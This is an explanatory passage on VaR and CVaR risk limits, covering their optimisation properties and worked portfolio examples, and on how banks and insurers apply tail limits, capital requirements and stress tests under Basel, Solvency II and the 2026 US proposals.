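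The admissible set under the VaR limit has two separate pieces, so it is not convex, and averaging two admissible splits can give an inadmissible one. A search that improves a portfolio in small steps may therefore stop at the best point in one piece even if the other piece contains a better one. A CVaR limit keeps the admissible set convex whenever the rest of the problem is convex.

VaR limits can also give convex sets. They do so at any confidence level above 50% if losses are normally distributed and linear in the policy. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) lists some wider families of distributions for which this holds. But an efficient search also needs a quick way to calculate the probability of a breach, and the paper calls the combination of convexity and quick calculation a "rare commodity". For example, if the loss is a weighted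 sum of independent, uniformly distributed quantities and the planner chooses the weights, the admissible set is convex for β above 50%, but no algorithm can calculate the probability both quickly and to high accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Software has made VaR easier to optimise. Sarykalin and colleagues describe a commercial package that could already do so in 2008 with thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of scenarios. However, Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Approximation to Value-at-Risk Constrained Programs*, still judged that the standard integer-programming approach could handle a few hundred scenarios but would be difficult to use with 10,000.

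### A conservative substitute for a chance constraint

Even a planner who cares only about the probability of a breach may prefer to limit CVaR, because a CVaR limit is easier to compute and every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint, which is the limit on that probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro call such a substitute conservative. It also excludes some policies that the chance constraint would admit.

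The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to the overshoot above a threshold ζ that is lower than the limit ω, the inequality gives

P(L > ω) ≤ E[max(L − ζ, 0)] / (ω − ζ).

If the right-hand side is at most 1 − β, the chance constraint holds. Rearranging that condition gives

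ζ + E[max(L − ζ, 0)] / (1 − β) ≤ ω,

which is the CVaR limit in the form used for linear programming. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, takes the same route.

Policy C shows how much the substitute can overstate the risk. With ω = 35 and a threshold of 0, the bound on the probability of a breach is 1.6 / 35, or about 4.6%, so C is admissible at 95%. With ω = 30, the bound is 5.3%, and no other threshold lowers it to 5%, so the CVaR limit excludes C even though C loses more than 30 in only 4% of cases. The bound is too high because it counts a loss of 40 as one and a third breaches of a limit of 30, and it would count D's loss of 400 as more than 13.

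Nemirovski and Shapiro looked for a tighter bound among all non-negative, non-decreasing, convex functions of the loss that equal 1 at the limit ω and exceed 1 above it. The mean of any such function is at least the probability of a breach. The CVaR limit uses a function that is zero up to some level ζ and then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at ω. Every function in the class is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at ω. Since it also cannot be negative, it lies on or above the CVaR function for some choice of ζ. CVaR is therefore the tightest approximation in the class, although methods outside the class can do better.

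Alternatively, the planner can draw random scenarios and require the loss to stay within the limit in every one. This works with any distribution the planner can sample from, but it may need a very large sample. With 200 decision variables and a permitted breach probability of 1%, a guarantee that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote requires 285,063 scenarios to be 99% sure that the resulting policy satisfies the chance constraint.

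Hong and colleagues measured how much expected return a planner can lose by limiting CVaR instead of VaR. They maximised the expected return of a portfolio with normally distributed returns, first under a VaR limit and then under the same limit on CVaR. With 50 assets, a confidence level of 95% and a limit of 0.10, the expected return was 0.467 under the VaR limit and 0.232 under the CVaR limit. With 100 assets, a confidence level of 90% and a limit of 0.15, the expected returns were almost equal, at 0.495 under the VaR limit and 0.485 under the CVaR limit.

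The large gap in the first case arises mostly because the CVaR limit is stricter than the VaR limit. For normally distributed losses, CVaR at 95% equals VaR at about 98%. The planner could have obtained the lower return by keeping VaR and raising its confidence level.

For planners who want to cap the probability itself, Hong and colleagues propose a method that recovers much of what they lose by limiting CVaR instead. It starts from the best policy under the CVaR limit and estimates how much that limit overcounts losses above ω. It then subtracts a linear approximation of this excess from the constraint and solves again. Each new policy satisfies the probability cap and is at least as good as the last. The procedure usually ends with the cap binding, and in their experiments the final policy was often the best possible.

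### The two limits in portfolio choice

Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2007), in *Mean–variance portfolio selection with ‘at-risk’ constraints and discrete distributions*, compared the limits on real share prices. They used 200 weekly returns on ten American stocks from March 1999 to December 2002. At a confidence level of 99%, VaR is the loss in the third-worst week and CVaR is the mean loss in the worst two. The investor in their example wants a high mean return and a low variance, and can sell shares short but has no risk-free asset. These are the results for the least risk-averse of the three investors they considered:

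| Limit at 99% | Mean weekly return | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 4.76% | 9.82% | 14.41% |
| VaR at most 8% | 0.71% | 4.28% | 8.00% | 13.49% |
| CVaR at most 8% | 0.61% | 3.87% | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| VaR at most 7% | 0.64% | 3.84% | 7.00% | 12.53% |
| CVaR at most 9% | 0.64% | 4.04% | 8.58% | 9.00% |

The two limits of 8% produce the same VaR but different tails. Under the VaR limit, the portfolio loses 8% in the third-worst week and an average of 13.49% in the two worse weeks. Under the CVaR limit, it loses about 8% in each of the three. The investor gives up a tenth of a percentage point of return per week for this protection, or roughly five points a year.

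However, this comparison gives the CVaR limit an advantage in controlling large losses. Alexander and Baptista (2004), in *A Comparison of VaR and CVaR Constraints on Portfolio Selection with the Mean-Variance Model*, show that a CVaR limit is tighter than a VaR limit with the same bound and confidence level. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, because both portfolios return 0.64% a week. The portfolio chosen under the CVaR limit has a VaR 1.58 points higher than the other and a CVaR 3.53 points lower. Each limit mainly improves the measure it applies to, but here the difference in CVaR is larger than the difference in VaR.

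A VaR limit can even make the worst losses larger. Alexander and colleagues compared minimum-variance portfolios with the same target mean return, chosen with and without the limit. For most high target returns, the VaR limit raised CVaR. Conversely, a CVaR limit raised VaR for most target returns at which it was binding.

The VaR-limited portfolios were also harder to find. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2016), in *On-Line Supplement for “Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with ‘at-Risk’ Constraints and Discrete Distributions”*, explain that their search could stop at a portfolio that was only locally optimal, so they restarted it from many portfolios, including twenty random ones. They could check their answers for the CVaR limit with a convex formulation.

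All these figures come from the same 200 weeks that Alexander and colleagues used to choose the portfolios, and each CVaR is the average loss over only two of those weeks. The figures show how the limits reshape a known distribution, but they are weak evidence about later losses.

Sarykalin and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten bonds and 1,000 scenarios. They minimised risk instead of limiting it, using the excess of either VaR or CVaR over the mean loss at the 99% level, and required the same minimum return in both cases. Compared with minimising the CVaR version, minimising the VaR version reduced VaR from 0.0023 to 0.0005 but raised CVaR by 13%, from 0.0073 to 0.0083. The largest loss rose by about 12%, from 0.0133 to 0.0148, although they describe the tail as about 20% longer by this measure. They also cite work by Larsen and colleagues on a credit portfolio with 20,000 scenarios,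 in which minimising VaR left the mean loss in the worst 1% of cases about 16% above its lowest attainable value.

### CVaR as a worst expected loss

CVaR also has a second definition, called its dual form, that makes no mention of a tail. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the scenarios, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1 / (1 − β). The new probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the highest expected loss that the adversary can produce. In symbols,

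CVaR = max E[QL], over all Q with 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1 / (1 − β) and E[Q] = 1,

where Q is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each scenario.

At 95%, the largest permitted factor is 20. For policy D, the adversary multiplies the 0.5% probability of losing 400 by 20, which makes it 10%, and reduces the probability of no loss to 90%. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 400 = 40, the CVaR found earlier. A higher β gives the adversary more freedom:

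| β | Largest factor | Highest probability of losing 400 | CVaR of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| 95% | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 100% | 400 |

With β = 0, the adversary can change nothing, so CVaR is the mean loss. At β = 99.5%, the adversary can make the loss of 400 certain. Under policy B, the adversary can make a loss certain at β = 90% by multiplying its 10% probability by 10, so raising β further does not change that policy's CVaR.

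The dual form shows why a CVaR limit is useful to a planner who distrusts the estimated probabilities. If D satisfies a limit of 40 at 95%, its expected loss is at most 40 even if the true chance of losing 400 is twenty times the estimate. This protection covers only scenarios the planner has included, because twenty times an estimated probability of zero is still zero.

The adversary's choice of probabilities also explains why CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of two projects held together is no higher than the sum of their separate CVaRs. The adversary must choose one set of probabilities for both projects when they are held together, but can choose the worst set for each when they are taken separately. Rockafellar sets out a more general result, that every coherent measure that scales with the size of the loss is the highest expected loss over some set of alternative probabilities.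 VaR cannot be written this way because it is not convex.

### The case for VaR

VaR is easier to explain, since "we will lose more than 5 in at most one year out of twenty" can be understood without averaging over a tail. It also suits decisions where the size of a breach doesn't matter. If a dam either holds or fails, and every failure costs the same, the designs differ only in their probability of failure. A CVaR limit can handle this case too, though less directly. If a failure costs 400, a CVaR limit of 20 at 95% caps the probability of failure at 0.25%.

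People within one firm may disagree about which measure to use. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest that a trader may prefer VaR because it restricts extreme risks less and the trader does not pay for the losses, whereas an owner who must cover them will probably prefer CVaR. They add that a board might use CVaR internally but report VaR to shareholders and regulators because it is lower.

The strongest argument for VaR is that it does not depend on the size of the largest losses, which are the ones a planner knows least about. Its estimates are therefore usually more stable than CVaR's at the same confidence level. Sarykalin and colleagues also point out that prices sometimes recover after heavy falls. A CVaR limit based on past data may then exclude assets just before they do well.

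In one test, Sarykalin and colleagues chose hedges for a mortgage lender by minimising different measures of the mismatch between the hedge and its target, then checked the results on scenarios not used to choose the hedges. Minimising a two-sided VaR measure gave a better CVaR on those scenarios than minimising CVaR's excess over the mean, with an average gain in the worst tenth of cases of 18.51 against 18.05. That comparison partly reflects a difference in average gains, which neither method tried to maximise. The second method did give a lower excess over the mean, at 0.690 against 0.922. Sarykalin and colleagues conclude that the best measure depends on the data, and advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail.

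But a planner who doesn't know how bad a loss might be has no reason to treat its size as irrelevant. D is admissible under a VaR limit of 5 whether the planner has measured the loss of 400 precisely or has no idea of its size. To exclude D with a VaR limit, the planner must raise β above 99.5%, where the decision depends on whether the probability of the loss is 0.5% or slightly more or less, so VaR then also requires accurate knowledge of the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues object to comparing the stability of the two measures at the same β, because CVaR describes a more extreme part of the distribution. In a credit-risk example they cite, CVaR at 95% equals VaR at 99%.

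A planner can also apply a CVaR limit using rough upper bounds instead of a precise estimate. If the planner knows only that D loses money in at most 0.5% of cases and never more than 1,000, its 95% CVaR is at most 0.005 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 100. D is admissible under any limit of 100 or more. Under a lower limit, the planner can exclude it until someone provides better evidence. If no upper bound on the loss is credible, the planner cannot check a CVaR limit, and a VaR limit would only hide the problem.

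### Entropic, spectral and maximum-loss limits

Several other measures also account for the size of extreme losses. The table applies a limit of 35 to each, with a confidence level of 95% for the first three. The spectral measure here is the average of CVaR at 90% and at 99%.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Admissible at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| CVaR | 1 | 10 | 32 | 40 | A, B, C |
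| Entropic VaR | 1 | 10 | 38.8 | 273 | A, B |
| Spectral measure | 1 | 10 | 28 | 110 | A, B, C |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 10 | 40 | 400 | A, B |

Under the original limit of 5, every measure here except VaR admits only A.

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced entropic value at risk in 2011. In its dual form, the adversary may multiply a scenario's probability by any factor, provided that the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old one is at most ln(1 / (1 − β)). Relative entropy is the mean logarithm of these factors under the new probabilities. At 95% confidence, the adversary can raise the probability of D's loss from 0.5% to about 68%, a factor of 137, while CVaR caps the factor at 20. Entropic VaR is never below CVaR at the same confidence level, so the same limit admits the same policies or fewer.

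Its main advantage is in computation. It can be written as

min over t > 0 of t × ln( E[exp(L / t)] / (1 − β) ).

When the loss is a sum of independent parts, the mean of its exponential is the product of the means of the parts' exponentials, which is often easy to calculate. CVaR has no such shortcut, and Nemirovski and Shapiro note that it can be difficult to calculate even when the parts have simple distributions. For such cases they propose a substitute, the Bernstein approximation, which Hong and colleagues write in a form that amounts to a limit on entropic VaR. But the exponential can also make entropic VaR useless. For a lognormal loss, which is common in models of insurance claims, the mean of the exponential is infinite, so the policy fails any finite limit.

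A spectral measure is a weighted average of VaR over all confidence levels, in which the weights never fall as the level rises. The mean gives every level the same weight, while CVaR gives no weight to levels below β and equal weight to those above. VaR is not a spectral measure because it places all its weight on one level and none on the higher ones. Rockafellar shows that weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels are coherent, so a planner can give extra weight to the far tail without losing the advantages of CVaR. The weights affect which policies such a limit admits. For example, D scores only 21 on an equal average of the mean loss and CVaR at 95%, so a limit of 35 would admit it.

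A CVaR limit approaches a maximum-loss limit as β rises. A maximum-loss limit of 39 would still exclude C, which entropic VaR would admit.

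## How do banks and insurers enforce tail limits, and what do stress tests add?

Banks and insurers control tail losses with internal limits, which cap the risk each part of a firm may take, and capital requirements, which make the firm hold enough of its owners' money to absorb bad losses. Stress tests supplement both by calculating the losses in a specified bad scenario, without assigning it a probability.

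### From the board to the trader

A bank's board sets out how much risk the bank is willing to take in a risk appetite statement. For the trading business, the board might cap the 97.5% CVaR of ten-day losses at $100 million. Senior managers divide this limit among the trading desks, and each desk head divides the desk's share among its traders.

Because CVaR is subadditive, desk limits that add up to $100 million keep the firm's CVaR within $100 million. But this can leave much of the firm's limit unused if the desks' worst losses rarely coincide. A bank may therefore give three desks limits of $60 million, $40 million and $30 million, a total of $130 million, and count on diversification to remove the extra $30 million. If all three desks use their full limits and their worst losses fall in the same scenarios, the firm's CVaR is $130 million, so the bank still has to check CVaR for the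 firm as a whole.

Traders usually work under simpler limits, such as a maximum position or a maximum loss from a 1% fall in prices. They can check these limits before each trade, whereas calculating a desk's CVaR requires simulating all its positions.

The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, require a bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own models to have a risk control unit independent of its traders. The unit compares risk with the trading limits every day and reports directly to senior management. The managers who review its reports must have enough authority to cut an individual trader's positions and the bank's total exposure. The Basel Committee also presumes that each trader belongs to one desk. A bank can make exceptions, but not merely to help a desk pass the tests of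 its risk model.

When a desk exceeds its limit, the risk control unit typically reports the breach, and the desk has to sell or hedge positions unless an authorized manager temporarily raises the limit. Rules that American regulators proposed in March 2026 would require each desk to have a written policy containing its limits and escalation procedures, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

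A desk can also breach its limit without trading, because the CVaR of its positions rises when markets become more volatile. Managers must then either raise the limit or sell into a falling market, and if many firms sell at once, prices can fall further. Because managers can raise the limit, it is a hard constraint for the trader but not for the firm.

### Capital requirements

Capital is funding that absorbs losses before depositors, policyholders or other creditors lose money. Most of it is shareholders' equity. In its simplest form, a capital requirement is the condition

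CVaR of L(x) at level β ≤ K,

where K is the firm's capital. This is a tail limit with ω equal to K, so the firm can loosen its own limit by raising more capital.

Policies A to D from the earlier examples show how the requirement affects a firm's choices. Their CVaRs at 97.5% are 1, 10, 40 and 80. A bank with capital of 50 can choose A, B or C, but needs another 30 before it can choose D, which loses 400 with probability 0.5%. Capital is costly because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If each unit costs 0.1 and the bank can raise as much as it likes, the policies compare as follows:

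| Policy | Benefit | Capital under 99% VaR | Benefit after cost of capital | Capital under 97.5% CVaR | Benefit after cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 2 |

D needs no capital under the VaR rule and is the best policy, but under the CVaR rule it is the worst and the bank chooses B.

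A capital requirement is therefore a hard constraint over a week or a month, when the bank's capital K is fixed. Over several years the bank can raise more capital, so the requirement works more like a penalty. A bank that can always raise capital at a cost of 0.1 per unit makes the same choices as a planner who subtracts 0.1 times CVaR from the benefit.

A bank can meet the requirement and still fail. If it holds 80 against D, it fails in the 0.5% of cases in which it loses 400.

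### The Basel market-risk standard

The Basel Committee's market-risk standard covers losses from changes in market prices. It formerly used a 99% VaR over ten days, according to an older Committee text. The capital calculation chapter of the current *Internal models approach* replaces this with a 97.5% expected shortfall, or CVaR.

When losses are normally distributed, the lower confidence level roughly cancels the switch to a stricter measure. The table gives both measures in standard deviations above the mean loss, along with the two measures that European and Swiss insurers use. The fat-tailed column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which very large losses are much more common than in a normal distribution.

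| Measure | Normal losses | Fat-tailed losses | Policy D (in units of loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR (old Basel standard) | 2.33 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 97.5% CVaR (new Basel standard) | 2.34 | 2.91 | 80 |
| 99.5% VaR (Solvency II) | 2.58 | 3.37 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR (Swiss Solvency Test) | 2.67 | 4.04 | 200 |

The change of measure alone raises the figure by about 0.5% for a portfolio with normally distributed losses and by 11% for the fat-tailed portfolio. It also raises D's measured risk from zero to 80.

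#### Calibration to a crisis

A bank that estimated expected shortfall from a calm year would get a low figure just before a crisis. The Committee therefore requires banks to estimate what their current portfolio would lose under the market movements of the worst 12-month period in a record going back to at least 2007.

Some of today's prices have no records going back that far, so the bank first calculates the stressed figure with a reduced set of risk factors, the prices and rates that drive its losses. It then multiplies the result by the ratio of the full model's current figure to the reduced model's. If the reduced model gives 40 in the stressed year and 10 in the latest year, and the full model gives 12 in the latest year, the stressed figure is 40 × 12 / 10 = 48. The ratio cannot be below 1. The reduced model's figure must also average at least 75% of the full model's over the previous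 12 weeks. In this example it is 83%.

As a result, the 97.5% level refers to the worst 2.5% of ten-day periods within a year that the bank selected because it was especially bad, rather than the worst 2.5% of all ten-day periods. This makes the requirement partly a stress test.

#### Liquidity horizons

Some positions take longer to sell or hedge than others. The Committee assigns each kind of risk factor a liquidity horizon, the time a bank should assume it needs to exit a position under stress. The horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies and 20 days for those of small ones. For credit spreads, the extra yield that risky borrowers pay, it is 40 days for companies with investment-grade ratings and 60 days for those with lower ratings. The volatility of credit spreads has a horizon of 120 days.

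The bank calculates expected shortfall over ten days and then adds further terms for the slower risk factors:

ES = √(ES₁² + 1 × ES₂² + 2 × ES₃² + 2 × ES₄² + 6 × ES₅²).

ES₁ is the ten-day figure when every risk factor moves. ES₂ to ES₅ are the ten-day figures when only the factors with horizons of at least 20, 40, 60 and 120 days, respectively, move. Each multiplier is the number of ten-day periods between one horizon and the next.

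Suppose a bank's large-company shares have a ten-day figure of 10, its high-yield bonds have the same figure from movements in credit spreads, and the two together have a figure of 14. Only the bonds contribute to ES₂, ES₃ and ES₄, so the combined result is √(14² + 5 × 10²), or about 26.4. The result for the shares alone would be 10, and for the bonds alone 10 × √6, or about 24.5. A desk that trades high-yield bonds therefore needs almost two and a half times the capital of a share-trading desk with the same ten-day risk.

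The Committee also limits how much diversification can lower the requirement. The bank calculates one figure for the whole portfolio and another by adding up separate figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The requirement uses the average of the two. In the example, the figures are 26.4 and 34.5, so the average is about 30.4. One reason for the limit is that correlations change in a crisis. According to the general provisions, they approached 1 or −1 for days at a time in several past crises.

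#### Where the standard does not use expected shortfall

Some risk factors have too few observed prices for a bank to model them reliably. For each of these, the bank must use a stress scenario at least as prudent as the 97.5% expected shortfall in a period of stress. If it cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the largest possible loss.

Under the standard, banks still use a one-year VaR at 99.9% to measure the risk that borrowers in the trading portfolio will default. The Basel Committee accepts that ordinary backtesting, which compares predicted losses with actual ones, cannot validate a model at that level. It therefore tells banks to rely more on indirect methods, such as stress tests and sensitivity analysis.

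#### Permission for each desk

A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its own model, and the supervisor grants or withdraws approval desk by desk. Each desk must keep passing two tests. The first is a backtest that counts exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the predicted VaR. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year, according to *Key IMA Measures*, a manual from the software company ActiveViam. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level over 250 trading days, so this test catches only models that greatly understate risk.

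The second test compares the profits and losses calculated by the desk's risk model with those calculated by the model the bank uses for its accounts. A large difference suggests that the risk model leaves out something important.

A desk that loses permission to use the bank's internal model must use the standardised approach, a formula with risk weights and correlations that supervisors set. According to Simpson Thacher's memo, American regulators calibrated their version conservatively, so it will probably require more capital than a bank's own model. Under the Basel provisions, a bank cannot exclude a desk from its internal model just because the standardised approach would require less capital. Any desk it does exclude must stay on the standardised approach for at least a year.

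### Solvency II and the Swiss Solvency Test

Solvency II sets the main capital requirement for insurers in the European Union at the 99.5% VaR over one year. According to the model, an insurer that holds exactly this much capital has a 0.5% chance of losing all of it within the year. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% tail value at risk, or CVaR, over one year.

The Swiss measure is about 3% higher than the European one for normally distributed losses and 20% higher for the fat-tailed losses in the table. Policy D shows the largest difference because its loss of 400 has a probability of exactly 0.5% and so falls just outside the European measure. An insurer that covered only this loss would need no capital under a 99.5% VaR and 200 under a 99% CVaR.

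The difference can disappear when the insurer writes more contracts of the same kind. With two independent contracts like D, the probability of at least one loss is just under 1%, so the 99.5% VaR rises from 0 to 400, which is also the 99% CVaR. An actual insurer's requirements may not differ by the same percentages as these tail measures, because the two regimes also value insurers' obligations differently.

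Most European insurers use the Solvency II standard formula rather than simulating a full distribution. The insurer calculates its loss under a series of prescribed shocks, such as a 39% fall in the shares of companies listed in developed countries, adjusted for recent market movements. It then combines the resulting capital requirements using prescribed correlations. If the requirements for two risks are 30 and 40 and the correlation is 0.25, the total is √(30² + 40² + 2 × 0.25 × 30 × 40), or about 55.7, compared with a sum of 70. Regulators chose the shocks to approximate a 99.5% VaR, so an insurer complies with a probabilistic limit by running what are in effect stress tests.

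Under Solvency II, an insurer that falls below the main capital requirement can keep operating, but it must submit a recovery plan within two months and normally restore its capital within six. If it falls below a lower minimum requirement, it has three months to recover before it loses its licence. The Swiss supervisor likewise intervenes more forcefully as an insurer's capital falls further below the requirement.

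### The American stress test

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks against a hypothetical recession every year. The results help determine how much common equity tier 1 capital each bank must hold. This capital is the most reliable kind and consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Regulators measure it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more.

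The process begins with a scenario covering about two years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading operations also faced a global market shock, a sudden change in many market prices at once. Banks with substantial trading or custody businesses also had to absorb the default of their largest counterparty.

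The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to project each bank's losses and revenue through the scenario, and from these it calculates the path of the bank's capital ratio. Since 2020, each bank's stress capital buffer has been the fall from its starting ratio to its lowest projected ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to a low of 9.8%, and its dividends for the year amount to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3.2-point fall plus the 0.5% for dividends, or 3.7%. Its total requirement is 9.7%, which is the buffer plus the 4.5% minimum for all banks and a surcharge of, say, 1.5% for its importance to the financial system.

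A bank faces different consequences for using its buffers than for falling below the minimum. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a bank must stay above the total of the minimum and the buffers to avoid restrictions on discretionary bonuses and on dividends and other payments to shareholders. The restrictions tighten in steps. If the bank in the example falls to 9%, it has 4.5 of its 5.2 points of buffer left and may pay out up to 60% of its recent income. If it uses up more than three-quarters of the buffer, it may pay out nothing. If it falls below the minimum, supervisors can intervene much more severely.

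In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above the minimum in that year's test. In the test scenario, they lost more than $708 billion on loans, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Income offset much of this, and their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. For a bank with the same fall, adding dividends of 0.5% would give 2.1%. This is below the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer would be 2.5%, and a slightly milder or harsher scenario wouldn't change it.

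The results did not change any requirement in 2026, because the Federal Reserve had decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that reflected public comments.

### Scenario limits compared with CVaR limits

A stress test becomes a scenario limit when a rule caps the loss in the chosen scenario s:

loss of policy x in scenario s ≤ K.

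To apply such a limit, a planner needs to know what would happen in the scenario but not how likely it is. Such limits are therefore useful for events with few precedents, whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. The scenario also shows managers how the loss would come about, which helps them decide which positions to change. Basel's general provisions require banks that use internal models to reflect stress-test results in their limits. If a test reveals a vulnerability, the bank must act promptly, for example by hedging, reducing its exposure or raising capital.

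The limit has no effect on losses in scenarios that nobody included. Suppose a supervisor chooses a recession scenario in which policy C loses 40 and the rare event that makes D lose 400 does not occur. A scenario limit of 50 admits both, and a limit of 35 excludes only C. A limit of 50 on the 97.5% CVaR would admit C and exclude D, provided the planner had included D's loss and estimated its probability correctly.

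In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary can raise the probability of any scenario up to a cap. A stress test in effect raises the probability of one scenario to 100%. A supervisor can also test several scenarios and require the bank to withstand the worst of them. Each additional scenario can only remove policies from the admissible set. If the tests covered every possible scenario, the rule would be a maximum-loss limit.

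The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the confidence level in a CVaR limit, but scenarios are harder to compare across years. Raising β makes a CVaR limit at least as strict for every policy, while a new recession scenario with a larger fall in house prices and a smaller fall in share prices may be stricter for a mortgage lender and looser for a securities dealer. For example, the Federal Reserve described its 2026 scenario as similar in severity to the previous one, but the scenario's smaller falls in interest rates reduced banks' projected gains on bonds and increased their projected interest income.

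#### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, a bank defines failure, for instance as capital falling below the minimum, and searches for the most plausible combinations of events that would cause it. The bank then decides whether any of these is plausible enough to justify changing its business. Supervisors in the European Union and the United Kingdom require banks to run such tests.

Suppose a bank fails if it loses 15. Its loss is three times the fall in share prices plus four times the rise in credit spreads, both measured in standard deviations. An ordinary stress test might move each factor separately by three standard deviations, giving losses of 9 and 12, both of which the bank would survive.

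If the two movements are independent and normal, the most likely combination that causes failure is a fall of 1.8 standard deviations in share prices and a rise of 2.4 in credit spreads. The loss is then 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 2.4 = 15. The normal model gives this combination the same probability density as a three-standard-deviation movement in one factor alone, so a bank that takes those single-factor shocks seriously has no good reason to ignore the combined one.

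This method can find scenarios that a committee would not have thought of, but only ones built from factors in the model. It also needs a way to rank scenarios by plausibility, which brings back some of the dependence on probabilities that an ordinary stress test avoids.

### How stress tests have changed lending and trading

If stress tests affect banks' choices, banks should move away from assets that lose heavily in the scenario. Suppose $10 billion of credit-card loans would lose 20% and $10 billion of mortgages would lose 2%, while their income is the same. The card loans would reduce capital by $1.8 billion more than the mortgages. If capital costs 10% a year and the 2.5% floor doesn't apply, the card loans must earn an extra $180 million a year to be equally attractive.

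Studies of American lending have found changes in this direction. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, found that tested banks reduced their supply of credit, particularly to riskier borrowers. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress tests and small business lending*, found that the most affected banks moved small-business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and charged higher interest rates on small loans. In risky areas, these banks mostly raised rates where they had branches and cut lending where they had none.

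Cortés and colleagues found no fall in total small-business credit, because smaller banks not subject to the tests took over some of the lending. The tests therefore changed which lenders bore the risk more than how much lending took place. This may help protect the largest banks, but whether it reduces risk in the economy as a whole depends on how well the new lenders can absorb losses. Both studies also cover years when large banks were adapting to other new rules, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the tests.

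The effect on trading is less certain. Federal Financial Analytics' *Market-Risk Capital Standards* (2023) assessed an earlier American proposal, which never took effect, that would have raised the capital banks must hold against market risk by as much as 70%. The regulators expected stronger banks to keep markets more liquid in a crisis, but Federal Financial Analytics warned that banks might abandon market-making (standing ready to buy and sell).

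### The rules at the end of 2026

The regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with a new package on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) confirms that the largest banks and others with significant trading would move from VaR to a measure based on expected shortfall. The market-risk rules would apply to smaller banks with more than $5 billion of trading activity, or with trading activity of at least 10% of their assets.

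Aiken and colleagues estimated how the package and the proposed stress-test changes would affect the common equity requirements of the largest and most internationally active banks:

| Change | Effect on required capital |
|---|---|
| New Basel rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for systemically important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress test: market shock and operational risk | −4.3% |
| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
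| Total | −4.8% |

Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, a legal commentary, gives the total as equivalent to about $42.1 billion. Within the Basel rules, requirements would rise for trading and fall for traditional lending. Simpson Thacher puts the increase for trading-related activities at 9.2%. But the stress-test changes would reduce projected trading losses, and Aiken and colleagues expected the combined requirement for market risk to stay roughly the same. The package would therefore tighten the CVaR-type limit on trading and loosen the scenario limit by a similar amount.

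The regulators accepted comments on the package until 18 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that only one Federal Reserve governor voted against it and describes a final rule as likely later in the year. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. For the first three years after the rules took effect, poor results in the test comparing the two profit-and-loss models would have no automatic consequences for a desk, but a desk that failed its backtest would immediately lose permission to use its own model.

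European regulators have delayed the Basel market-risk rules several times, partly because they did not want their banks to face stricter trading rules than American ones. In June 2025, the European Commission postponed its version by a year, to 1 January 2027. The British regulator, the PRA, chose to follow the Basel design, which uses expected shortfall and requires permission for each trading desk. In July 2025, it proposed delaying the internal-models part until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of its Basel package. For insurers, the revised Solvency II applies from 30 January 2027 and keeps the 99.5% VaR.

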